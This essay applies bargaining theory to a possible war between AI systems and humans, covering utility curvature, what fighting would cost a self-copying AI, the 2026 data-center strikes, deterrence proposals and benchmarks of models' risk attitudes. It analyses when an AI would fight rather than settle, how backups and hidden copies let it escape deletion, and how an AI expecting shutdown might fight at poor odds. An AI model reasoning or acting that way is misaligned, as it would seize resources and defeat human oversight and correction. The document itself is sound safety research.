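In a dispute over a fixed prize, the only part of the utility curve that affects the bargaining range is the part between getting nothing and getting the whole prize. A ceiling on utility becomes important when the size of the prize changes.

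### Costs that stay fixed as the prize grows

Suppose an agent wins a prize worth V with probability p, and fighting costs it K whether it wins or loses. For a linear agent, the cost as a share of the prize is K/V, which falls towards zero as the prize grows. If two linear agents fight over $1 million and fighting costs each of them $10, each agent's cost is 0.001 percent of the prize, and the bargaining range is 0.002 percent of it.

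An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) behaves differently. Its utility from wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−aw</sup>,

where a is a positive number that sets how cautious it is. Utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it. *Risk-Averse AIs*, which proposes training AI systems to approximate this function, mostly uses a = 0.01 per dollar. A CARA agent accepts the same bets however rich it is, so its starting wealth can be set at zero.

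After a war the agent has V − K if it wins and −K if it loses, which gives an expected utility of

p(1 − e<sup>−a(V − K)</sup>) + (1 − p)(1 − e<sup>aK</sup>).

If fighting were free, its expected utility would be p(1 − e<sup>−aV</sup>). The difference between the two is

(e<sup>aK</sup> − 1)(1 − p + pe<sup>−aV</sup>).

Dividing this by the utility of the whole prize, 1 − e<sup>−aV</sup>, gives the relative cost, which is the c<sub>A</sub> of Fearon's model. As V grows, e<sup>−aV</sup> goes to zero, and the relative cost tends to

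(1 − p)(e<sup>aK</sup> − 1).

The factor 1 − p appears because an agent that has won a vast prize hardly misses K, so the cost matters almost only if the agent loses, which has probability 1 − p. With even odds, a = 0.01 and K = $10, the relative cost is about 0.05, more than 5,000 times the linear agent's relative cost for a $1 million prize.

The next table adds a logarithmic agent. All three agents have $100 of savings, even odds of winning and a cost of $10. The last three columns give each agent's reservation share in dollars.

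| Prize | Relative cost: linear | Relative cost: logarithmic | Relative cost: CARA | Minimum: linear | Minimum: logarithmic | Minimum: CARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | $40 | $31 | $28 |
| $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | $490 | $213 | $59 |
| $1 million | 0.00001 | 0.006 | 0.05 | $499,990 | $9,387 | $59 |

The logarithmic agent's relative cost also falls towards zero as the prize grows. The same is true of any risk-neutral or risk-averse agent with unbounded utility, because the value of winning grows without limit while the loss from K does not. Even so, the logarithmic agent bargains less hard as the prize grows. The minimum share it will accept falls from 31 percent of the smallest prize to less than 1 percent of the largest, while the linear agent's rises from 40 percent to almost 50.

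A low relative cost of war therefore narrows the bargaining range only if the agent has no other reason to settle. The linear agent has none, but the logarithmic agent also dislikes the gamble, and dislikes it more as the prize grows relative to its savings.

The CARA agent's relative cost of 0.05 also needs careful reading. In dollars, a cost of $10 lowers its minimum by exactly $10, just as it does for the linear agent. For a very large prize, the CARA agent's minimum is

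(1/a) × ln(1/(1 − p)) − K.

With an even chance of winning $1 million and no cost of fighting, the smallest settlement the agent would accept is about $69. It would accept so little mainly because it dislikes the gamble. But if fighting cost about $69 or more, it would concede the whole million rather than fight.

These sums depend heavily on a. *Risk-Averse AIs* also considers an AI whose a is 10,000 times smaller. This AI is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small, valuing an even chance of $2,001 at about $1,000. But it would accept about $693,000 in place of an even chance of an unlimited fortune. Fighting would have to cost this AI about $100,000 for its relative cost to be 0.05.

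### Costs that grow with the prize

If war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, a linear agent's relative cost is p × d, however large the prize. Two linear agents whose war would destroy a fifth of the prize therefore have a bargaining range of 20 percent of its value, whether it is worth $100 or $1 trillion.

When the prize is large, this damage barely lowers the utility of the CARA agent with a = 0.01. The agent's relative cost is about 0.06 for a $100 prize, 0.0001 for a $1,000 prize and practically zero for a $1 million prize. Even if the war destroyed 99 percent of the $1 million, the winner would keep $10,000, which gives this agent nearly the maximum possible utility.

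A threat to wreck the prize therefore deters a linear agent better than a nearly satiated one, which is better deterred by a threat to its own modest holdings. A small offer would still be enough to satisfy a nearly satiated AI if it trusted the offer. But if it did not expect humans to deliver, the prospect of ruined cities and factories would give it little reason to hold back.

When a war has both kinds of cost, a linear agent's relative cost is K/V + pd. K/V approaches zero as the prize grows, so whether war over a very large prize stays costly depends on whether the damage grows in proportion to the prize. A war over a data center could destroy most of it, but a war on Earth for control of the resources in space would leave distant galaxies untouched, so d would be tiny. The takeover described in *Risk-Averse AIs*, in which an AI gambles for the whole universe, is closer to the second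 case.

Lost trade is another cost that may grow with the stakes. In an economic model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), war prevents trade between two countries and can destroy resources, but it also secures the winner's gains and ends spending on arms. Whether peace is stable depends partly on how destructive war is and how much each side values the future. A linear AI that earned a lot by trading with humans would count all its lost earnings as a cost of war, unless it expected to do the same work for itself after winning.

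### Small chances of vast prizes

If an agent's utility is unbounded, then for any sure payment and any chance of success, however small, some prize is large enough to make the agent gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* treats this as a major reason to prefer a bounded utility function. The size of the prize depends on the utility function. A linear agent will turn down a sure $1,000 for a 1 percent chance of any prize above $100,000, so realistic prizes can tempt it. A logarithmic agent with $100 of savings needs a prize of about $10<sup>106</sup>, more dollars than there are atoms in the observable universe, so for a logarithmic AI the problem is almost purely theoretical.

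Salamon describes an extreme case of an AI that wants far more copies than the known universe could hold. If it sees a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that strange physics would allow 10<sup>200</sup> copies, that chance outweighs everything it could do with ordinary resources. Salamon suggests that such an AI may still be fairly risk-averse over ordinary resources, because its ability to do physics experiments does not grow in proportion to how much of the universe it controls. It should take a small laboratory for certain if that would serve nearly as well as a galaxy, but should gamble if the experiments needed almost everything.

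A peace deal can also cover a vast prize, so the possibility of one does not by itself favor war. Suppose an AI and humans agree to split all future resources equally, including any that new physics makes available. A linear AI values this deal as much as an even chance of winning everything, so it prefers the deal if fighting would destroy or use up anything it values. The possibility of a vast prize makes these losses relatively smaller, which narrows the bargaining range, but war is better for the AI only if the deal leaves out part of what the winner would get.

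The St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle, raises a deeper problem for unbounded utility. A casino flips a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, and a linear agent would give up any finite sum to play once. A logarithmic agent with no other money values the game at $4, and a CARA agent with a = 0.01 values it at about $7. Payouts that grow fast enough would make the game infinitely valuable to any agent with unbounded utility, including the logarithmic one, but not to an agent whose utility has a ceiling.

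An agent that values the game infinitely makes strange choices. Its winnings are always finite, so it would give them back, and even pay a fee, to play again. It has no reason to prefer a version that pays $1 more on every result, because both versions have infinite value. It would also give up any sure sum for a one-in-a-trillion chance to play. This last choice violates the condition that small changes in probability must not reverse a preference, so an ordinary utility function cannot represent its choices over all gambles.

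The usual reply is that no casino has unlimited money. If the casino can pay at most $1 billion, the game is worth only about $31 to a linear agent. The prize in Fearon's model is also finite, so the paradox does not arise there. An AI that is unsure how large the prize could be can't use this reply as easily, because it may assign some small probability to every size.

The paradox is a reason for a reflective AI to cap its utility. But if the cap were far above anything at stake in a dispute, the AI's utility would still be linear over the prize, and it would bargain exactly as before.

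### Why an AI might be linear in resources

The simplest reason an AI might have linear utility is that it values each copy of something equally. If each copy takes the same amount of material, twice the material is worth twice as much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a more general version of this argument about what people might want after the arrival of superintelligence. Among the views of population ethics that satisfy some standard technical axioms, only those that are linear in population size imply that the value of doing good today does not depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past. An AI that valued each region of space separately would likewise value ten identical regions ten times as much as one.

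An AI whose goal has diminishing returns can still be almost risk-neutral about a prize if the prize is small compared with the total it cares about, just as an agent that already owns far more than the prize is. Forethought argues that people who care about the total amount of good in the universe will value their own contribution almost linearly if they can change only a little of that total. Suppose an AI has logarithmic utility over all the paperclips that exist, and the existing stock is 1,000 times the size of the disputed prize. It would demand 49.99 percent of the prize to forgo a costless war at even odds. This reasoning does not apply to an AI that cares only about the paperclips it makes itself, or to a CARA agent, whose choices do not depend on what already exists.

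Growing wealth could have a similar effect. Forethought argues that very rich people will quickly satisfy their wants that have diminishing returns, then spend mostly on any linear wants they have. In its example, a person gets √x in utility from x dollars of basic goods and 0.025 from each dollar spent on a linear good. They spend the first $400 on basic goods and everything after that on the linear good.

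An AI with these preferences and no savings would accept as little as 31 percent of a $1,000 prize rather than fight a costless war at even odds, but it would demand at least 49.98 percent of a $1 million prize. The CARA agent with the very small a does the reverse, as it is almost risk-neutral over $1,000 and very cautious over a fortune. An AI's choices in small disputes may therefore be a poor guide to its choices in large ones.

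Evidence from rich people gives this argument only limited support. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that great wealth might shift people towards their preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns. Altruistic preferences are a natural candidate, since one person cannot easily run out of people to help. But Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 percent of the income they could spend without touching their capital.

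Selection could also favor linear agents. *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that people with diminishing returns may end up controlling few resources because they turn down risky strategies with high rewards. For example, they might swap uncertain claims on distant galaxies for safe resources near Earth. The same could happen among AI systems. Suppose 1,024 linear agents each take ten bets, each equally likely to triple their wealth or wipe it out. On average, one survives, with 59,049 times its starting wealth. If 1,024 cautious agents started with the same amount and refused every bet, the survivor would own about 58 times as much as all of them together. So even if most AI systems were cautious, the one rich enough to contest a great prize might not be. This depends on AI systems being free to make such bets with their own resources.

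Repeated bets give even a cautious agent a reason to act as if its utility were linear. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a choice between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. An agent with the utility √w and no savings takes the $40. But if it must make the same choice three times and commit to one option throughout, it prefers the three gambles, because wins and losses partly cancel out. This argument doesn't apply to CARA agents, which reject any number of independent repetitions of a bet they would reject once. It also fits a war for everything poorly, because a side that loses may never get to bet again.

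Finally, training may encourage risk neutrality, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward. If developers reward a trading agent in proportion to its profits, any caution that lowers its average profit also lowers its average reward. A reward that levelled off as profits grew would encourage caution.

### Why it might not be

Much current training does little to shape an AI's attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that if an AI can only pass or fail a task, its best policy is to maximize its chance of passing, whether it is linear, cautious or risk-seeking. Strict pass-or-fail training is rarer than it seems, because developers often add penalties for long answers and other adjustments. *Risk-Averse AIs* also predicts that graded rewards will become more common as AI systems train on tasks such as running businesses, where success comes in degrees.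 The reward scale would then start to shape attitudes to risk.

A pass-or-fail resource target can make an agent gamble. Suppose a trading agent passes only if it finishes with at least $100. If it has $50, it should prefer an even chance of doubling its money to a sure $90, which would still be a fail. An agent that carried this habit into a dispute would be risk-seeking below its target and indifferent to gains beyond it.

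Many goals also have diminishing returns. Salamon suggests that most AI systems people could design may have such goals, so they would seek resources, but less strongly than a linear agent would. An AI that wants to prove a theorem gains much more from its first thousand computers than from its next thousand. Even a paperclip maximizer would get fewer paperclips from each extra unit of effort, because more distant stars are harder to reach.

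Cooperation is more attractive to an AI if a small share of resources can satisfy its goals. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how much the AI expects to gain by cooperating compared with fighting. He concludes that AI systems that could threaten humanity, but could not be confident of winning, are less dangerous than analyses of very powerful systems suggest. This argument is weakest for an AI with linear utility, because a small share of resources gives it only a small share of what it wants.

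The bargaining range can still be wide if the humans are easy to satisfy and the AI is not. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a future in which most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. A linear AI could take the place of the second group. Forethought is much less hopeful about two groups that both have linear goals, because they can gain much from a deal only if the same resources can serve both goals. For two linear AI systems with different goals, there would usually be nothing to bargain over except the resources that fighting would use up or destroy.

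An agent's circumstances can also change how much risk it takes, even if its utility function stays the same. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) shows that agents that have to stop when their resources run out can act as if they were risk-averse or risk-seeking. For example, a linear AI that needs $10 to keep running, and expects to earn far more later, should not stake its last $10 on an even chance of $25. But if it has only $5 and must pay $10 by tonight to keep running, it should accept even poor odds of doubling its money. An AI that expects humans to shut it down even if it doesn't fight is in much the same position, and may fight at odds that a linear agent with a secure future would refuse.

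## Do copies and cheap hardware lower the cost of fighting?

An AI that can copy itself can replace a lost combatant almost for free, so it avoids one of the heaviest costs of war. It still has to pay for chips, power supplies and data centers, which are slow and expensive to replace. Even if fighting became very cheap, the bargaining range would nearly close only if the parties were also close to risk-neutral.

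### What war would cost an AI

| Cost of war | For a human state | For an AI that can copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Permanent | Small, if a backup survives |
| Equipment | Large | Large for chips, smaller for uncrewed weapons |
| Wealth | Lost output and trade | Lost computing time and trade |
| Damage to the prize | Ruined cities, farms and factories | Only the parts it has a use for |
| Delay | Years of lost growth | Small for a patient AI, large for one in a race |
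| Exposure to third parties | Neighbors may exploit its weakness | The same, and it may need others to sell it chips |
| The leader's fate | Loss of office, prison or death | Deletion or retraining, unless a copy escapes |

The biggest difference between human and AI losses in war is in lives. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. If a missile destroys a machine running one copy, another machine can load the same weights and continue its work. The AI loses only what the destroyed copy had learned since its last backup. An AI that cares about its goal and not about any particular copy would hardly mind, but one that valued each copy's survival would see the loss as closer to a death.

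Copying also creates the danger that an enemy could capture the weights, run the AI privately, and test how it responds to one situation after another. A captured soldier would reveal less, because a soldier knows only part of an army's plans.

The number of copies of an AI that can work or fight at once depends on its hardware. An AI that loses one of ten equal data centers still has its weights, but it can run only nine tenths as many copies until it replaces the building and the chips. Losing hardware therefore does some of the harm to an AI that casualties do to a state.

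Damage to the prize matters to an AI only if it values what the fighting destroys. An AI with no use for houses or farmland would not care about losing them, unless it expected to trade with the people who lived there. But it would care about losing power plants and chip factories, which humans want too.

Delay could matter either less or more to an AI than to a state. An AI that expects to make paperclips for billions of years loses little by starting ten years late, but an AI competing with other AI systems could fall permanently behind in a few months.

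Defeat could be worse for an AI than for most states, because the humans who beat it would probably delete or retrain every copy they found. A hidden copy would reduce this danger, but it could do nothing until it found new hardware to run on.

### How long it takes to replace a data center

Data centers have long suffered cyberattacks, but physical attacks on them are new in 2026, according to Egypt Independent. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime.

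AWS was far too optimistic about the repairs. It first expected to restore connections within hours, then warned that recovery would take at least a day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By March 3 it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On September 15, more than six months after the attack, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, and it gave no date for restoring service, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

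Repairs might take less than six months in a safe place, because here the war continued. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the drones did. But an AI at war might not have a safe place to rebuild, since data centers are large, immobile and hard to hide. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, points out that data centers' guards and fences can keep out intruders but not missiles.

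The customers' data was much easier to save than the buildings. In a statement quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. AWS could not recover data that existed only in the worst-hit facilities. An AI's weights would likewise survive only if a copy existed elsewhere.

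Moving elsewhere also requires spare capacity. Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted by Chan, said Amazon can usually cope with losing one data center, but that losing several in the same area could leave too little capacity to handle all the work. A war that destroyed many data centers at once could leave an AI with too few machines to run its many backups.

Amazon plans to spend $6 billion on a new data center campus in Louisiana, Haranas reports. That is less than 3 percent of the $220 billion the company has committed to capital spending in 2026. A company this rich can afford to lose a campus, but it may not be able to replace one quickly, because computing capacity is scarce, according to the head of an AWS partner company who spoke to Haranas.

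Replacing lost hardware is even harder for a side that others will not sell to. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by the Russian technology company Yandex. These housed all of its working supercomputers, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Yandex has not said whether the supercomputers were damaged. The IT expert Mikhail Klimarev said that if they were, replacing the chips could take a long time, because Russia has to import them indirectly from sellers who do not fear sanctions. An AI at war with humans could face a similar embargo unless it controlled chip factories.

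The table converts rebuilding time into a cost of war. It assumes that a war destroys a fifth of an AI's computing capacity, that the AI's output falls in proportion, and that the disputed prize is worth four years of its normal output. It also assumes the AI is risk-neutral, and it leaves out the price of the new hardware.

| Time to replace the lost capacity | Output lost, in years | Cost as a share of the prize |
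|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 2 years | 0.40 | 0.10 |

An AI that needed two years to rebuild would have the same cost of fighting, 0.1, as the parties in most of the earlier examples. The cost would fall to 0.01 if the AI could rebuild in about ten weeks, much faster than AWS has managed in the Gulf, or if rebuilding still took two years but the prize were ten times as valuable.

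### Cheap war and attitudes to risk

The effect of a lower cost of fighting on the bargaining range depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. The next table shows the width of the range when two identical sides have even odds of winning and costs are measured in utility.

| Cost to each side | Both risk-averse (r = 0.5) | Both risk-neutral (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

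When the costs of fighting fall to a tenth of their original level, the risk-neutral pair loses nine tenths of its bargaining range, while the cautious pair loses less than a quarter. The cautious pair would still have a range of 0.50 if fighting cost nothing.

Even mild caution widens the bargaining range. With costs of 0.01, a pair with r = 0.8 has a range of 0.18, almost as wide as for a risk-neutral pair with ten times the costs. A slight taste for gambling narrows the range, which at these costs disappears once r passes about 1.03.

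In a war between an AI and humans, copying would lower only the AI's cost of fighting. The table shows how the bargaining range changes when the cost to the AI (A) falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the cost to the humans (B) stays at 0.1.

| Attitudes to risk | Range when A's cost is 0.10 | Range when A's cost is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| A risk-neutral, B with r = 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
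| Both with r = 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.24 to 0.84 |

For the risk-neutral pair, A's reservation share rises from 0.40 to 0.49, which shrinks the range from 0.20 to 0.11. The deals that disappear all favored the humans. If the two sides always settled in the middle of the range, A's share would rise from 50 percent to 54.5 percent, so cheap copies would benefit the AI even without a war.

If the humans are cautious, the bargaining range is still 0.35 wide. But if the AI is risk-seeking, its low cost of war makes it more likely that no split is acceptable to both sides. When the humans are risk-neutral and war costs the AI 0.1, this happens once the AI's utility exponent passes about 1.79. If war costs it 0.01, the threshold falls to about 1.40.

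A range of 0.11 still allows a deal if nothing else prevents one. But in the earlier example where A makes a demand without knowing B's cost, the same fall in A's cost nearly doubled the chance of war.

### Evidence from drones

Armies already use some weapons without human crews, which gives some evidence of how states respond when losing a weapon no longer means losing its crew. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

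In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the response to a shootdown depends on whether the aircraft had a crew. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the U.S. response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard. The scenarios were otherwise the same.

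| Aircraft lost | Teams | Teams that recommended military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 0 |
| Crewed plane | 3 | 3 |

Seven teams is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed plane to exactly those three.

The teams that lost a drone preferred milder responses, such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Their members joked about the loss, and one summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them, for example by picking targets where few people would die.

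Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 U.S. military officers about a similar incident, offering five responses that ranged from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been captured or rescued instead of killed. Deaths therefore explain only part of the difference. Price probably explains little of it, although a Predator costs just over $4 million and a comparable crewed plane costs $17 million. When Iran shot down a $130 million U.S. Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack.

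These results show how American officers react to a single loss in a hypothetical crisis. Elected leaders might worry more about public opinion than officers do. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones.

Drones may also lead states to use force more often. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which U.S. presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Another of his wargames suggested that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they do not expect retaliation. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate.

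The bargaining model can explain the extra conflicts, since states should be more willing to fight when fighting costs them less. It explains the restraint less well, because it represents war as a single gamble for the whole prize and leaves out small incidents that could either end or escalate.

This restraint probably would not carry over to AI. The drone teams had lost little, but they also feared a wider war, in which people would die. An AI that could replace its losses cheaply at every stage would have less reason to fear one. The humans fighting it would still lose people, so they might respond more like the teams that lost a crew. Two AI systems fighting each other with machines might both show restraint, but only if a larger war would destroy something they valued.

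### What humans could threaten

Restraint also depends on what each side can threaten. Goldstein argues that human enemies can limit a war partly because both sides have civilians and cities, so each can spare the other's in the hope that its own will be spared. AI systems may have no cities or territory, and they may have no civilians, because any general-purpose system could join the fighting. Humans would then have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own population.

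Other familiar limits on war could fail for similar reasons. Biological weapons may not harm an AI, so the two sides would not share an interest in banning them. Distance protects human states because armies grow weaker far from home, but it may not protect anyone from an AI that operates through computer networks.

Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war.

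| Choices | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose limited war | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A limited, B total | 0 | 0.3 |
| A total, B limited | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both choose total war | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both choose limited war, but a side does worse by choosing it if the other chooses total war. If the payoffs are utilities, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose A is an AI that suffers less in a total war, so that its payoff when both choose total war is 0.2 instead of 0.1. It should then choose limited war only if it thinks the humans are more than 67 percent likely to do so. Smaller losses in a total war can therefore make a war harder to limit, even when both sides would still prefer a limited one.

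The attacks of 2026 weaken Goldstein's point about territory. An AI has to run somewhere, and Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest AI campuses will become high-value strategic targets. States have already begun attacking data centers in retaliation for similar attacks. Ukraine hit the Yandex sites in response to Russian strikes on its own data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The United States attacked an Iranian data center after Iran bombarded several of its neighbors' data centers, Egypt Independent reports. Data centers could also be targets in a war between humans and an AI.

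Data centers would make imperfect hostages, though, because humans depend on them too. The strikes on Yandex disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. Goldstein adds that data centers may be in cities, where an attack on the AI would also kill people. An AI with backups could also move its work out of a threatened site, as AWS's customers did. A threat to attack hardware would be stronger if the AI owned the hardware, needed it and could not quickly replace it.

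Several of Goldstein's proposals would give AI systems more to lose or make the two sides more alike:

- Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, so that each side had noncombatants to protect.
- Humans could publish a "price list", an idea Goldstein takes from Szilard's writing on disarmament in 1955. It would match each human city to a computing cluster that the AI would lose if it attacked that city.
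- Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war might be fought over its borders instead of everywhere.
- AI systems could have physical or partly biological bodies, which would give both sides a reason to limit the same weapons.
- Humans could give AI systems property and contract rights, so that they could trade and would lose that trade by fighting.

A price list would work only if the AI valued the cluster enough to be deterred. A cluster it could replace in ten weeks would be a poor match for a city. The list would also have to change as rebuilding became faster or the AI spread its work over more sites.

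An AI with territory, property and trade would have more to lose in a war, which could directly widen the bargaining range. In the risk-neutral example, raising the AI's cost of war from 0.01 back to 0.1 would widen the range from 0.11 to 0.20 and lower the AI's reservation share from 0.49 to 0.40. This would work only if humans left the AI's holdings alone in peacetime, since an AI that expected to lose them anyway would lose nothing more by fighting.

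These holdings could also make the AI stronger. A territory with its own power plants and chip factories would give the AI a base for war as well as something to lose. If its chance of winning rose from 50 to 60 percent while its cost of fighting rose from 0.01 to 0.1, its reservation share would rise slightly, to 0.50. Assets that the AI values but cannot easily use as weapons, such as income from trade, would reduce this problem.

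## What risk attitudes do current AI models show?

Several recent AI models are close to risk-neutral when they choose between a sure payment and a simple gamble, while most older models are cautious. None of the main studies found a consistently risk-seeking model. But the same model can look neutral in one test and cautious in another. Models also sometimes act aggressively in simulated crises, though this need not be because they are risk-seeking.

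### From cautious to nearly risk-neutral

The most direct evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a paper from the research organization Rethink Priorities. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The tokens had no use outside the game. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15, and each model faced each choice 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it would pick each option half the time.

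The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model will usually score about 9.5 on this test. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles when offered a sure 9 but takes a sure 10 switches somewhere between the two.

| OpenAI model | Certainty equivalent, in tokens | As a share of the 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 | 47% |

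The trend was less regular among the smaller versions of these models. GPT-4.1 mini was very slightly risk-seeking, at 10.02, while the much later GPT-5.4 nano was cautious, at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, models of all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models simply work out which option has the higher average payoff and choose it. Early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the arithmetic easier, but most older models could already do it. Two other AI models classified the written reasons behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average. Most of the models that made these choices stated an average in at least 93 percent of cases, and it was rarely wrong.

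The main change is therefore in how much weight models give to the result. In OpenAI's models, the share of average-maximizing answers that ignored the surrounding story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that the written reasons may not be the real causes of a choice, but the choices moved in the same direction. In six of the seven model families they compared, the newer model chose the option with the lower average less often than the older one.

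A model that treats the question as an arithmetic exercise will answer like a risk-neutral agent even if it doesn't care about tokens. If it used the same procedure to decide whether to fight over resources, it would bargain like an agent with linear utility. But it might not use that procedure in a real dispute, where the odds and payoffs are rarely given in advance.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models. Showing the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the two options moved it by 0.95. Neither change affected GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or xAI's Grok 4.6. Rethink Priorities calls Opus 5 the most stable in the text of its paper, but larger numbers in the paper's table mean less stability.

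### Caution over dollars, computing power and other people's money

Some models that appear risk-neutral over tokens are risk-averse over dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested bare gambles for money, including an even chance of $400 or nothing, and the figures below come from that test. A risk-neutral model would score about $190 on the test's scale of sure amounts.

| Model | Sure sum worth as much as an even chance of $400 |
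|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $172 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $165 |
| Kimi K3 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $123 |
| GLM-5.2 | $65 |

Opus 5 is only mildly cautious here, and three other models are much more cautious. The wording can matter a lot. Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of 20 tokens for itself at 10.44 tokens, which is slightly risk-seeking, but it would accept $123 in place of an even chance of $400, which is strongly risk-averse.

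Several models became more cautious in another test as the stakes rose. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. A linear agent would value the gamble at its average throughout. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued it at about 5 percent below its average at the lowest stakes and about 15 percent below at the highest. The discount grew from 10 to 24 percent for Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8 percent for GPT-5.6. Tests with small stakes may therefore understate how cautious these models would be over a large prize.

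Some models' risk attitudes also depended on who would receive the tokens. Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.10 when playing for itself, 9.48 when playing for another AI and 7.98 when playing for a person. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were also much more cautious when playing for a person, while GPT-5.6 gave the same answers for every recipient. An AI might therefore have a different reservation share when it negotiates for a government than when it negotiates for itself.

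An AI is more likely to compete for computing power than for game tokens. When Opus 5 was told that more tokens would bring it more processor cores, its certainty equivalent fell from 9.10 to about 8.6. It fell to about 8.0 when the model was told that the tokens would determine how strongly its later answers were steered toward helpfulness. GPT-5.6 did not react to either stake. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to convince the models that these consequences were real, so the results measure how a model responds to the description of a stake.

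Opus 5 stood out most in the longer scenarios, where it was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen. In one, an AI could either make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14 over the gamble, which averages 45. The reasons it gave were that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes.

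That choice may show little about the AI's attitude to risk, because an agent that doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it. In a dispute over an off-switch, such an AI would have a low reservation share even if it were risk-neutral about everything it did want.

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious in one scenario. A manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a fund with a fixed annual return and one with an even chance of returning 12 percent or 2 percent a year for a decade. GPT-5.6 sometimes accepted a fixed 5.5 percent. The risky returns average 7 percent, and because returns compound, a manager who cared only about the average final sum would want a fixed return of about 8 percent. Both models gave reasons a human adviser might give, such as the hardship a shortfall would cause retirees. Both were risk-neutral over tokens, but not in this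 setting, where advice about prudence is familiar.

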